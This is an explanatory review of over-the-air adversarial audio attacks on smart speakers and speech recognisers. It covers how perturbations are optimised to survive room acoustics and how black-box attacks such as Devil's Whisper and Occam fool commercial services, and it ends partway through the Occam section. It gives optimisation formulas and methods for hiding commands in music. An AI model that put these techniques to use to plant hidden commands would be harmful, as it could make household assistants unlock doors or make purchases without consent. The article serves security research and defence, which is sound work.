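# Over-the-air adversarial attacks on smart speakers and the liveness checks meant to stop them

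## How a smart speaker handles a command

A smart speaker is a household device that takes spoken commands through built-in microphones, acts on them, and answers through its own loudspeaker. Examples include Amazon's Echo, Google Home and Apple's HomePod. The software that interprets the commands is called a voice assistant (Alexa on the Echo, Siri on the HomePod). It now runs on other kinds of device too, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display in the line-up that Amazon (2026) announced in October.

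A smart speaker acts on sound, and the speech it picks up can come from a person or from a television, phone or laptop. Here, "loudspeaker" means anything that plays recorded or generated sound, and "smart speaker" means the device that takes commands.

Some security researchers have tried to build adversarial examples that work when played from a loudspeaker in a real room. These are sounds that an attacker has altered so that a speech system transcribes something other than what a person hears. Others have worked on liveness detection, which is deciding whether a sound came from a live person or a loudspeaker. Both depend on what happens between the microphone and the action, so this section follows one command through the device. Suppose someone on a sofa asks a smart speaker to turn off the kitchen light while the speaker is playing music and a television is on in the corner.

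### One command, step by step

The request is already degraded when it reaches the microphones. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons: the voice loses power over distance, walls and furniture reflect it so that it smears over time, and other sounds, such as the television, mix in. The smearing is usually described by the room impulse response, which is what a microphone records when a single click sounds in the room, first the direct sound and then all its echoes. In a typical living room, the echoes take 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to fall by 60 decibels. A recogniser works on slices of sound that last roughly 25 to 128 milliseconds, so every slice contains echoes from earlier ones.

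Using several microphones helps a great deal with recognising distant speech. In one public test, people read newspaper sentences from two to three metres away, and a 2014 baseline system with a single microphone got 49% of the words wrong. A stronger speech model cut that to 22.2%, and adding several microphones and strong echo removal cut it to 6.14%.

The device's own music interferes with a command more than the room does. Apple's *Optimizing Siri on HomePod in Far‑Field Settings* puts the playback at 30 to 40 decibels above a distant voice at the HomePod's six microphones. Because the device has an exact copy of what it is playing, it can estimate how that signal travels from its loudspeakers to each microphone and subtract the result, a step called echo cancellation. At high volume, the subtraction still leaves a residue 10 to 20 decibels above the voice, which a neural network then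 suppresses. Alexa devices work similarly. *Realizing Petabyte Scale Acoustic Modeling* (2019) describes processing the microphone and playback channels into one cleaned signal, using beamforming to emphasise speech from one direction and suppress sound from the others.

Echo cancellation cannot subtract a television's sound, because that sound is missing from the playback channel. A beamformer will also emphasise a voice from a television as readily as one from a person in the same place. Apple treats a television as a competing talker, and the HomePod's software splits the mixture into separate streams.

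The speaker next checks the audio for its wake word. *Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-device Speech Processing* (2022) describes this check, called keyword spotting, as the step that activates Alexa, Google's Assistant and Siri. Siri runs a very small recogniser all the time, which turns each instant of sound into probabilities over speech sounds and adds these up into a score for the phrase "Hey Siri". If the score is high enough, the assistant wakes. The HomePod also uses this score to choose which audio stream to send on to full recognition. In Apple's tests with a competing talker, this selection lowered the rate of missed wake words by 29 percentage points compared with noise reduction alone.

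This is the first stage at which the speaker can misread a sound. The score measures how closely an audio stream resembles the wake phrase, whatever produced it, so a sound in which a person notices no phrase may still clear the threshold. The speaker can also accept commands for longer after the phrase than it used to. Alexa+, the version of the assistant that Amazon presented in 2025, needs to hear its name only once and then follows the conversation, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant*. During that conversation, a sound from the television presumably doesn't have to pass the wake-phrase check.

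Then comes speech recognition proper. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, set out the usual steps. The software cuts the signal into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It rescales those numbers to imitate human hearing, with more weight on the frequencies of speech. A neural network turns each frame's numbers into probabilities over characters or speech sounds, and a decoder searches for the likeliest sentence. In the classical form that the 2019 paper on Alexa gives, the recogniser picks the word sequence

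$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W}\; p(X \mid W)^{\kappa}\, P(W)$$

where $X$ is the sequence of acoustic measurements, $p(X \mid W)$ comes from an acoustic model and says how well the sound fits the words $W$, $P(W)$ comes from a language model and says how likely anyone is to say those words, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two. Newer end-to-end systems fold both models into a single network.

Most adversarial examples target the speech recognition step. The recognizer outputs whichever sentence scores highest, so the attacker slightly shifts the measurements in many frames of audio until a different sentence wins. Abdullah and colleagues add that in many systems, engineers designed the method for computing those measurements, and the system did not learn it through training. The method only approximates the ear, so an attacker can look for sounds that the two process differently.

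Some assistants replace the recogniser with an audio language model, which takes sound as input and answers or acts on it directly. A misreading can then do more than produce a wrong transcript, because the same model also decides what to do. It is unclear how far this applies to Alexa+. Cassinelli's *Amazon Alexa+ AI assistant now available free for Prime members* quotes Amazon's statement that the service runs on large language models from Amazon and Anthropic, which leaves open whether those models receive sound or text from a separate recogniser.

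A device may also run speaker verification, which decides whether a voice belongs to a particular enrolled person ("speaker" here means the human). The first stages match those of recognition, but instead of decoding a sentence, the system outputs a probability that the voice is that person's. It can wrongly accept a stranger. It can also identify the voice correctly and still be fooled by a good recording of the enrolled person.

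Finally, the assistant carries out the command, such as turning off the kitchen light. It has already interpreted the speech by this point, but the possible harm depends on what it is allowed to do. At the 2025 launch of Alexa+, Amazon showed it reserving a restaurant table, ordering a car and sending a text message. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that by October 2026 an Echo could book a whole holiday on a spoken request. Abdullah and colleagues considered bank transactions and smart door locks.

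### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker usually needs very little access to a smart speaker. In *Sok*, a survey of voice-controlled systems, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who knows the device's brand and model and may own an identical one. They also assume that the platform is sound and its communications are encrypted, which rules out attacks through the operating system, hardware or network. The attacker can still use a loudspeaker within earshot of the device, such as a hacked television. If the sound comes from a video that someone in the room chooses to play, the attacker does not need to break into anything.

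In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. In an over-the-line attack, the sound file goes straight to the model. Researchers often test over the line, which is realistic against an online service that accepts audio files, but an attacker who has hacked a television cannot send a file to the Echo beside it. Sound does have one advantage over images for an attacker. An altered picture has to be in front of a particular camera, but Yakura and Sakuma (2018) pointed out in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* that one broadcast over a building's loudspeakers could reach every phone inside.

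The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the route. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including all its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the sound changes the output (the gradient). In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. Commercial assistants are typically black boxes, and buying the same device does not reveal their internals. An attacker could instead build the sound against an open model and hope that it also fools the closed one, which is called transferability. Abdullah and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found it extremely unlikely for adversarial examples that rely on gradients. Such examples failed to transfer even between two copies of one system with the same architecture, training data and random seed. They report that attacks on the feature computation depend less on the particular model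 and work better than gradient-based ones when the attacker has limited access.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker's simplest aim is to issue a command that nobody in the room gave. Playing recorded speech through a loudspeaker can do this, but anyone at home will hear it. An adversarial example hides the command in an ordinary sound, such as a song, by adding a perturbation, a sound that people in the room should notice little or not at all. This requires a targeted attack, which aims for one chosen wrong result, in this case a transcript of the attacker's command. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong result. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) thought untargeted attacks were usually uninteresting for speech, since an attacker gains little by making a system misspell a word. Such an attack could still stop a household's commands from working.

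Changing a user's command is harder. The loudspeaker has to play the perturbation while the user is talking, and the attacker does not know in advance what the user will say or when. The attacker would therefore need a universal perturbation, one that works when added to many different utterances. Carlini and Wagner left open whether these exist for speech systems.

Impersonating a user is an attack on speaker verification, and it may not need a perturbation. In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the user's voice to the device. The attacker can also use synthetic speech in the user's voice, or an adversarial example in which a perturbation makes the verifier accept someone else's voice.

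Liveness detection is attractive because it depends only on the source of the sound, not on the words or the speaker's identity. Xu and colleagues class it as a defence for the whole system, unlike measures that protect a single layer. A reliable check would stop both a command hidden in a song and a replayed recording, because both come out of a loudspeaker. The changed command is a less clear case, because part of what reaches the microphones is a live voice.

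### Counting successes and errors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt and as the result. Yakura and Sakuma played each of their sounds ten times and counted a success only when the transcript matched the target phrase perfectly, which is a strict rule. Xu and colleagues list the maximum distance at which an attack works as a second measure, and a success rate without a distance is of little use for judging the risk in a living room. A low rate can also mislead, because an attacker may be able to play the sound many times, for example through a television. If each play worked one time in ten, and the plays were independent, ten plays would give the attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Plays in the same room from the same spot are probably not independent,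 so the true figure could be lower.

A liveness check's false acceptance rate is the share of loudspeaker sounds it accepts as live, and its false rejection rate is the share of live commands it refuses. If a device accepts 10 of 200 recordings and refuses 20 of 1,000 live commands, its false acceptance rate is 5% and its false rejection rate is 2%. Most checks compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so the designer can adjust the threshold to lower one rate, which raises the other. If the device accepts 6 of the recordings and refuses 30 of the commands under a stricter threshold, both rates are 3%. The rate at which the two are equal is called the equal error rate, and it is the usual single number for comparing checks.

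Researchers find the equal error rate convenient, but a manufacturer has little reason to set a product's threshold there. At a 3% rate, a household that gives twenty commands a day would see about four refusals a week, and people return devices that ignore them. The manufacturer would probably loosen the threshold, which lets through more loudspeaker sounds than the equal error rate suggests. Apple reports a similar compromise for the HomePod's wake word, where it balanced false alarms against missed wake words by experiment to suit the user. A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary recordings is also a poor guide to performance against an adaptive attack, one whose designer knows the defence and works around it.

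### An attack that stopped at the loudspeaker

Research on targeted audio attacks usually starts from Carlini and Wagner's work on DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text neural network that they ran in Mozilla's implementation. Their attack was white-box and fed audio files directly to the model. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's speech dataset, and picked ten wrong phrases at random for each. For each pair, they looked for the quietest perturbation that would make DeepSpeech output the wrong phrase exactly. They succeeded with all 1,000 pairs.

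Carlini and Wagner measured loudness as the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the original recording. The average was −31 decibels, so the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. They compared this to the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. But 95% of cases fell between −15 and −45 decibels, and at the loud end a listener might well notice something. They ran no listening test and invited readers to judge the samples by ear.

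The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music, which contained no speech, as a chosen phrase. The added noise was somewhat louder in this case, at −20 decibels relative to the music. Making DeepSpeech transcribe a spoken sentence as nothing took noise below −45 decibels, which suggests that silencing a command is easier than forging one.

Random noise too faint to disturb the recognition of ordinary speech was enough to break these adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner could make them withstand artificial noise by making the perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder. But they wrote that the examples "do not remain adversarial after being played over-the-air". Yakura and Sakuma attributed this to the room's reverberation and to noise from the loudspeaker and the microphone. Carlini and Wagner concluded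 that their attack posed a limited threat in the real world, but said they expected later work to overcome this limitation, as had already happened with adversarial images.

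## How an adversarial sound survives playback in a room

A short formula accounts for most of what happened to Carlini and Wagner's examples between the loudspeaker and the microphone. If $x$ is the original sound and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the microphone records

$$y = (x + \delta) * h_L * h_R * h_M + w$$

Here $h_L$, $h_R$ and $h_M$ are the responses of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone to a single click, $w$ is background noise, and the star stands for convolution. An attacker who sends a file straight to the model only has to get $x + \delta$ right. Over the air, the recogniser receives $y$, which depends on a room the attacker may never have seen.

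Convolution adds up echoes. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, a paper on attacking the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi, use a single response $h$ for the whole path from loudspeaker to microphone. For a played sound $s$, leaving out the noise, each recorded sample is

$$y(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} h(k)\, s(n-k)$$

where $h(0)$ is the strength of the direct sound, $h(k)$ is the strength of whatever arrives $k$ samples later, and $M$ is the length of the response.

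### One perturbation, two rooms

Suppose a perturbation alternates between 1 and −1 with every sample, and the room adds a single echo of strength 0.6 that arrives one sample after the full-strength direct sound. The first recorded value is 1, because no echo has arrived yet. The second is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, the third is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the recording keeps alternating at an amplitude of 0.4.

If the echo comes back inverted, with strength −0.6, the recorded samples after the initial 1 are −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, then 1.6, and they keep alternating at an amplitude of 1.6. The attacker plays the same sound in both rooms, but the recorded perturbation is four times as strong in the inverted-echo room as in the plain-echo room, a difference of 12 decibels.

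Moving a piece of furniture can change the amplitude as much as inverting the echo does. Recognisers commonly take 16,000 samples a second, and Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* that sound travels about 2.1 centimetres between samples. If the path of the plain echo grows by 2.1 centimetres, the echo arrives two samples late instead of one, lines up with a sample of the same sign and raises the amplitude from 0.4 to 1.6.

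The outcome also depends on frequency. A slowly changing perturbation, whose neighbouring samples are nearly equal, comes out at about 1.6 in the plain-echo room and about 0.4 in the inverted-echo room. Real rooms have many echoes, which together strengthen some frequencies and weaken others in a pattern that shifts whenever the loudspeaker or microphone moves.

### What each part of the path does

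Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Metamorph*, tried to measure each source of distortion separately. They played Carlini and Wagner's examples in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs echoes, through a high-end loudspeaker with a fairly flat response. Four phones recorded the sound from half a metre away. Every transcript contained wrong characters, so the phones' microphones were enough to break the attack even without echoes. The four microphones did have similar response curves, presumably because manufacturers tune them all for speech, and an attacker can plan for that shared response.

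The room's reflections matter more as the distance grows. At half a metre in an office, the direct sound was far stronger than the reflections, and the transcripts were only slightly worse than in the chamber. At 8 metres, that gap had narrowed and the adversarial examples never worked. The loss of volume alone did no harm, because the recogniser normalises loudness first.

To test the effect of noise, Chen and colleagues mixed recordings of voices, music and engines into the adversarial file. The examples survived almost intact when they were more than about 26 decibels above the noise. Background voices interfered the most, with recognition of the target phrase dropping quickly between 26 and 22 decibels, so conversation in a household can make the attack harder.

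Playback also shifts the sound in time. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, starts a new frame every 320 samples, and a perturbation tuned to one division into frames can fail under another. Dörr and colleagues added less than a twentieth of a second of silence to the start of such examples and fed them straight to the model. The transcripts differed from the target phrase by up to 30 characters. Varying the silence at random while building the perturbation almost eliminated this problem for audio fed straight to the model.

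Building the examples with the shifts helped much less in a furnished room with the microphone 10 centimetres from the loudspeaker. Across four examples, the average transcript was 18 to 30 characters away from target phrases of 22 to 51 characters, compared with 19 to 35 for examples built without the shifts. But DeepSpeech's transcripts of the unaltered recordings were also wrong by 15 to 24 characters in that room, so some of the failure was due to the recogniser itself.

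### Optimising for many rooms at once

If an attacker could measure $h$ in the victim's room, building a perturbation around it would be easy. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the attacker would first have to hack the device and make it send back a recording. The published attacks look instead for a perturbation that works on average over many rooms. Yakura and Sakuma minimise an objective that, apart from a filter that keeps the perturbation within frequencies that ordinary devices reproduce well, amounts to

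$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H},\; w}\Big[\, \ell\big( f((x+\delta) * h + w),\; t \big) \Big] + \epsilon \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the recogniser, $t$ is the phrase the attacker wants, and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the recogniser's output is close to $t$. $\mathcal{H}$ is a collection of room responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rooms drawn from $\mathcal{H}$ and over random noise. The last term penalises loud perturbations, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of that penalty.

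The idea comes from computer vision. Schönherr and colleagues credit it to Athalye's group, which averaged over many views of an object to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle. The audio version averages over rooms instead of views.

A white-box attacker can optimize this objective with gradients because convolution is easy to differentiate. Changing one played sample by some amount changes the recorded sample $k$ steps later by $h(k)$ times that amount. The simulated room therefore acts like an extra layer at the front of the neural network.

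The two rooms of the worked example show why averaging helps. The plain-echo room removes most of the strength of a perturbation made only of the fast, sign-flipping sound, and the inverted-echo room does the same to one made only of slow changes. An optimiser that has to succeed in both rooms will tend to use some of each, since one component always comes through strongly. It could also make the fast sound 2.5 times as loud, which would bring its strength in the plain-echo room from 0.4 back up to 1, but the loudness penalty discourages that.

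Studies differ mainly in how they obtain the rooms they optimize the attack for. Yakura and Sakuma used 615 impulse responses that other researchers had measured in real places. Schönherr and colleagues simulated box-shaped rooms with random sizes, reverberation times, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) used a neural network to generate new rooms at every step, so the perturbation could not overfit to a fixed set. In simulation, this produced the exact target phrase in 86% of trials, compared with 14% to 48% when they drew from a fixed set of 32 or 128 rooms.

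When Chen and colleagues relied on averaging alone, with 370 measured responses, their examples worked about 60% of the time at 2 metres in a real building and never at greater distances. The perturbation had apparently picked up peculiarities of the rooms and devices in the collection. They therefore trained a second network to predict, from the sound's features, which environment it had passed through, and adjusted the perturbation to make those predictions less accurate. This extended the range to 6 metres.

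The basic method of averaging over room responses remains in use. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) averages over 615 real room responses to make a perturbation meant to protect people's speech from automatic transcription. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does much the same for music aimed at translation models, with recorded human speech laid over the music as noise.

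### The cost in audibility

A perturbation must be louder to survive playback in a range of rooms. Its loudness is usually measured by the signal-to-noise ratio, which here compares the power of the original sound with the power of the perturbation. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and a higher figure means a quieter perturbation. Ettenhofer and colleagues averaged 22.7 decibels for an ordinary over-the-line attack and 15.6 when they optimised over rooms, so the more robust attack used about five times the perturbation power.

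When Yakura and Sakuma left out room responses and kept only the noise and the frequency filter, they could still get a phrase recognized over the air, but the perturbation had to be stronger than the music it was hidden in. The music was 4.2 decibels weaker than the perturbation for a cello piece and 3.8 decibels weaker for a pop song. With room responses included, the music was 9.3 and 11.8 decibels stronger.

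Overall power is only a rough guide to what people hear. A strong tone makes weaker tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't notice. An attacker can use it to compute, for each moment and frequency of the original recording, the level below which an added sound should go unheard, and keep the perturbation under that level.

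Keeping the perturbation under the hearing threshold makes it harder for the attack to survive playback in a room, because the attacker can add sound only at the times and frequencies where the original is loud. If the music in the worked example masks the fast component but not the slow one, the attacker has to drop the slow one, and the attack then fails in the plain-echo room. A perturbation just under the threshold is also closer in level to the background noise.

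Schönherr and colleagues measured in their laboratory how hearing thresholds affect the attack. They made three batches of twenty examples, with progressively longer simulated echoes, and played them at the lab's shortest reverberation time. Kaldi transcribed 12 of the 60 perfectly without hearing thresholds, but only 2 with them. The thresholds also raised the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words relative to the length of the attacker's phrase, from between 33% and 42% to between 63% and 70%.

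Two later papers report results that seem to show the opposite. In simulation, Ettenhofer and colleagues got a word error rate of 26% when they combined room averaging with masking, and 37% when they combined it with a simple loudness penalty. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) got no exact transcripts in a real playback test without masking and 40% with moderate masking, which he had not expected.

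Longer optimisation is a plausible explanation for Protopopov's result. His program tightened the masking requirement in steps, each time only after the target phrase came out correctly in all of more than 700 simulated rooms. The masked example took 11.5 hours to generate and the unmasked one took 1 hour, so the masked one was also optimised for far longer against simulated rooms. He played each example ten times, so 40% means four plays. When Ettenhofer and colleagues tested in a real office, the masked version did slightly worse than the unmasked one, though both failed almost completely. Of these results, the measurements on Kaldi are the most direct evidence about masking in a real room.

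### Five tests with a real loudspeaker

All five attacks below were white-box, and each was aimed at a single recogniser.

| Test | Recogniser | Place and distance | Plays per example | Kept the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | One meeting room, 0.5 m | 10 | Room, distance, loudspeaker, microphone |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Adjustable laboratory and three other rooms, 1 to 6 m | 5 | Loudspeaker and microphone |
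| Chen and colleagues | DeepSpeech | 29 spots in one office building, up to 8 m | 100 | Building and loudspeaker |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | A SpeechBrain model | One small office, 0.5, 2 and 3 m | 10 | Room, loudspeaker, microphone |
| Protopopov | wav2vec 2.0 | Not stated | 10 | Loudspeaker and microphone; no comparison of rooms or distances |

Yakura and Sakuma report the highest success rate, 100%, but only for versions they selected because they had worked every time. They hid three phrases of two or three words in two four-second music clips. For each combination they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and then reported the quietest version that had worked on every play, both through the loudspeaker and through an FM radio in the same room. They apparently calculated the success rate from the same plays they used to select the version,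 so it might well have been lower on ten new plays. An attacker without access to the room could not have made this selection.

Schönherr and colleagues tried to remove that requirement, and their success rates were much lower. In their laboratory, with the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone, the best result was 5 perfect transcripts from 20 examples, at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds. At 0.65 seconds there were none, or 2 when they simulated longer echoes. These examples used speech as the original sound. With music, 1 of 20 worked, and with birdsong none did. They then tested examples in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, where 4 of 60 worked.

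They argue that, despite the low success rates, an attacker needs only one example that works, and can generate a batch and keep the most robust. This is partly right, since one success in a living room could be enough to open a door. But the attacker has to choose that example somewhere other than the victim's room, and the published counts do not show whether the same examples worked in different rooms.

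Chen and colleagues report by far the strongest results for rooms that the attacker had not measured. They hid 20 short commands in 9 pieces of music and 11 spoken sentences. With a clear line of sight, the louder version of the attack always worked within 5 metres, but its success rate fell to 90% at 6 metres and 50% at 8 metres. A quieter version, which altered less of the recording and shaped the perturbation to resemble a familiar sound such as music, stayed above 90% up to 3 metres and fell to 5% at 8 metres.

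The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Except in the noise tests, the background was about 35 decibels, as in a quiet room, while the loudspeaker played at up to 75. When the noise rose to 50 decibels, the quieter version's success rate dropped to around 60%, while the louder version still worked well. Of the four victim phones, the iPhone and the Samsung transcribed nearly every command as the attacker wanted, but the cheapest did so only 50% to 65% of the time. The loudspeaker was again the high-end model from the chamber test. An attacker can buy a good loudspeaker, but one who hacks a television has to use the television's own speakers.

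Ettenhofer and colleagues could not reproduce anything like this. They used 50 recordings of read speech and four target sentences of four to nine words. In simulation, the version optimised over rooms had a word error rate of 37%. In their office, the rate was 95% at half a metre and 99% at 3 metres, and the attack never produced the exact phrase. They suspect that the simulation left something out, possibly the way the loudspeaker and microphone colour the sound. Chen and colleagues' chamber measurements fit that explanation.

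Protopopov's tests, in which he removed one ingredient at a time, are also consistent with it, though they rest on very few plays. His full method succeeded in 4 of 10 plays. It succeeded in 2 without the simulated device responses, in 1 without random time shifts, and in none without room simulation.

The gap between these papers probably has several causes. Long sentences are harder to hide than short commands, and Chen and colleagues found that success fell as they packed more characters into a recording. The 2023 attack also lacks their extra step against room-specific quirks. The recognisers, loudspeakers and original sounds differ too. Nobody ran two of these attacks in the same room on the same model, so the papers don't show which cause matters most. The 90% figure alone would lead a reader to overestimate how reliable the technique is when others use it.

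### Walls, doors and knowledge of the room

A smart speaker may sit behind a sofa or around a corner from the television. When an obstacle blocks the direct path, the microphone receives only reflections, so the room changes the sound more. Schönherr and colleagues put the loudspeaker under a table in two rooms and outside an open office door in a third. One of the 60 adversarial examples worked, and it was played from outside the door.

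Chen and colleagues put obstacles such as walls and a wooden partition between the devices and tested 20 positions. The louder version succeeded more than 85% of the time at 11 of them and did worst in a corner near walls, tables and monitors. The quieter version did so badly without a line of sight that they advise against using it there. An attacker who hides the loudspeaker behind an obstacle, where it is least conspicuous, would therefore need the more audible sound.

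It isn't clear how much an attacker gains by knowing the room. Schönherr and colleagues compared adversarial examples built for generic rooms with examples built for simulated rooms close to the real one and checked against an acoustic response measured there. They conclude that the generic examples clearly did better, and the word error rate for speech was lower with them, at 42% against 65%. But both kinds produced 6 perfect transcripts out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong.

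Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite. They had no measurement of their office's reverberation time, so they tried several ranges and kept the one that worked best, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. With the shortest target sentence, the word error rate fell from 95% to 75% and the success rate rose from 0 to 8.4%. Two of the 50 recordings succeeded on every play and accounted for nearly half of those successes. Trying ranges required access to the target room, so this result is weak evidence about an attacker working from a distance.

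### What listeners notice

Researchers tend to call an attack imperceptible when nobody hears the hidden command, and the attacks do well by that standard. Yakura and Sakuma played each of their six best clips to 25 people online, and no one made out the target phrase. When listeners saw a list of eight phrases that included the right one, at most 8% picked it, fewer than guessing would give, and most said they were not sure.

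Many more of the same listeners, between 32% and 56%, noticed something abnormal in the sound, which they compared to a bad phone connection or birds in the background. The signal-to-noise ratio of the six clips ranged from 13.4 decibels, where the perturbation was quietest, to 0.2 decibels, where it was loudest. At 0.2 decibels the perturbation was about as strong as the music, and it still hid the phrase.

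Chen and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to compare each adversarial example with its original. The volunteers judged only 2% to 12% of the examples to be the same as the original, but in at least 98% of the rest they noticed no change in the words. Most attributed the noise to a cheap loudspeaker or a poor microphone. In a second round, the volunteers heard clips in random order and said whether each was an original. They said yes for 89% of the originals, 42% of the examples made with the quieter method from music, and 20% of those made with the louder method from speech.

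The 2023 study shows the trade-off most directly, because the same 25 people judged recordings with masking, room averaging, both or neither. They rated 82% of the untouched recordings as clean, compared with 36% of the examples that used only masking and were not designed to survive a room, 6% of those that used both, and 2% of those that used only room averaging. When they compared the combined version with the original, nobody called the two identical, and the combined version still failed in the real office.

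These people were listening for faults, and nearly two-thirds of the group in the 2023 study wore headphones. Someone cooking with the radio on would presumably notice less, and might think any noise came from the radio. Schönherr and colleagues used calculated thresholds instead of a listening test, and Protopopov says his best examples still sound like noise.

### Old recognisers, recorded files

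None of the five tests played the sound to a smart speaker. The experimenters recorded it with a phone, a laptop or a separate microphone and gave the recording to the recogniser as a file, so it did not go through a wake-word check, echo cancellation, or a beamformer combining several microphones. Those steps might remove part of a perturbation, or they might help it by removing the room's echoes, and the tests don't show which. Attacks on closed commercial systems have to deal with this processing without the gradients that all five methods need.

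The recognisers are also old. Kaldi dates from 2011, DeepSpeech from 2014, and wav2vec 2.0, the target of the 2026 test, from 2020. Newer models are trained on much more varied recordings, which may make them harder to fool after playback. They may equally be easier to fool, because a recogniser that copes well with echoes will also preserve more of an attacker's signal. In the test by Dörr and colleagues, DeepSpeech could not reliably transcribe clean speech from 10 centimetres, so its resistance to a perturbation in the same room is weak evidence about models that can transcribe such speech.

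A newer recogniser can still be fooled over the line, at least by an untargeted attack. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their sounds using Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser. They altered an internal representation of the speech and used a neural network to turn the result back into sound, so there is no separate layer of noise on top. Whisper-small's word error rate on English speech, measured this time against what the person had really said, was 75%, compared with 5% for the clean recordings. The rate was 53% on Whisper-large, a bigger model that was not used to build the sounds.

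These figures are for sound files, so they don't show how much of the effect would survive playback through a loudspeaker in a room. The goal was also easier than in the five playback tests, because any wrong transcript counted as a success. A sound like this could stop a household's commands from working, but it could not issue a chosen command, such as one to unlock a door.

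## Results against commercial speakers and speech services

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple keep the models behind their assistants private, so an attacker targeting an Echo or a Google Home cannot compute the models' gradients. The attacker can either design the sound to fool a substitute model and hope it also fools the real one, or send sounds to the real system and adjust them based on the responses.

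Sending one audio clip and getting back a transcript is called a query. Attackers usually query a company's speech-to-text service, which software developers pay to use, then play the finished attack audio to the company's device. This assumes that the service and the device run the same or similar recognisers.

### Building on a stand-in

The simplest stand-in for a commercial recognizer is an open model with no connection to it. *CommanderSong* (2018) used Kaldi to hide spoken commands in songs, then played the songs through a loudspeaker to a phone app from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech recognition company. Two of the three commands always worked and the third never did. *CommanderSong* also put one song in a YouTube video and broadcast it by radio, and the app transcribed the command both times. But DeepSpeech transcribed none of the commands when it received several of the songs as files.

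In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) found that the method barely worked on Google's speech-to-text service, which transcribed only fragments such as "phone". They then trained a stand-in model on the service's transcripts to copy it. This took about 5,100 queries of about 25 seconds each, and only 25% of the attack sounds made with the stand-in worked on the service, compared with over 90% for an earlier attack on image recognition services that used 800 queries. They attribute the gap to the complexity of speech systems, which extract features, score sounds and apply a language model before producing a transcript.

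They solved this by copying much less of the target. They trained a small model mainly on ten commands, which took only about 1,500 queries. They then built each sound by alternating between this model and Kaldi, a larger, better-trained recogniser with no connection to the target. This combined the features recognisers have in common, from Kaldi, with the target's peculiarities, from the small model.

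Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, made no queries in their attack on devices, NI-Occam. They used Kaldi as the only stand-in, and blended the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition into a piece of music instead of looking for the smallest change that would fool Kaldi.

Such attacks may transfer between systems because their audio contains traces of the real command. Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-based examples failed to transfer even between two copies of one system, and there is no particular reason for a perturbation tuned to one model's quirks to work on another.

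People can sometimes hear traces of the commands hidden in the music. Zheng and colleagues played the sounds that had worked on the devices to 37 volunteers. Depending on the device, the volunteers reported hearing someone talking in 26% to 32% of cases, and made out most of the command on first hearing in 4% to 12%. An ordinary recording of the command laid over the music worked less often (20% of the time, compared with 52%), and volunteers always heard talking in it.

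### Following the service's answers

Some services return a confidence score with each transcript. The score helps attackers a great deal, because they can use it to tell when a small change has brought the sound closer to the target phrase, even if the transcript is still wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that companies could stop returning scores, which ordinary customers hardly need. Of the five speech-to-text services they tested, three already returned only a transcript.

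With only transcripts to go on, a failed attempt doesn't show which direction to try next. The attack that Zheng and colleagues call Occam avoids this problem by starting from a sound that already works, a synthetic recording of the command. It then moves that sound towards a harmless recording $x$ and keeps only the changes that leave the transcript intact. In symbols, it looks for the sound $x'$ that minimises

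$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if } f(x') = t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the service's transcript, $t$ is the command and $D$ measures the distance between the two sounds.

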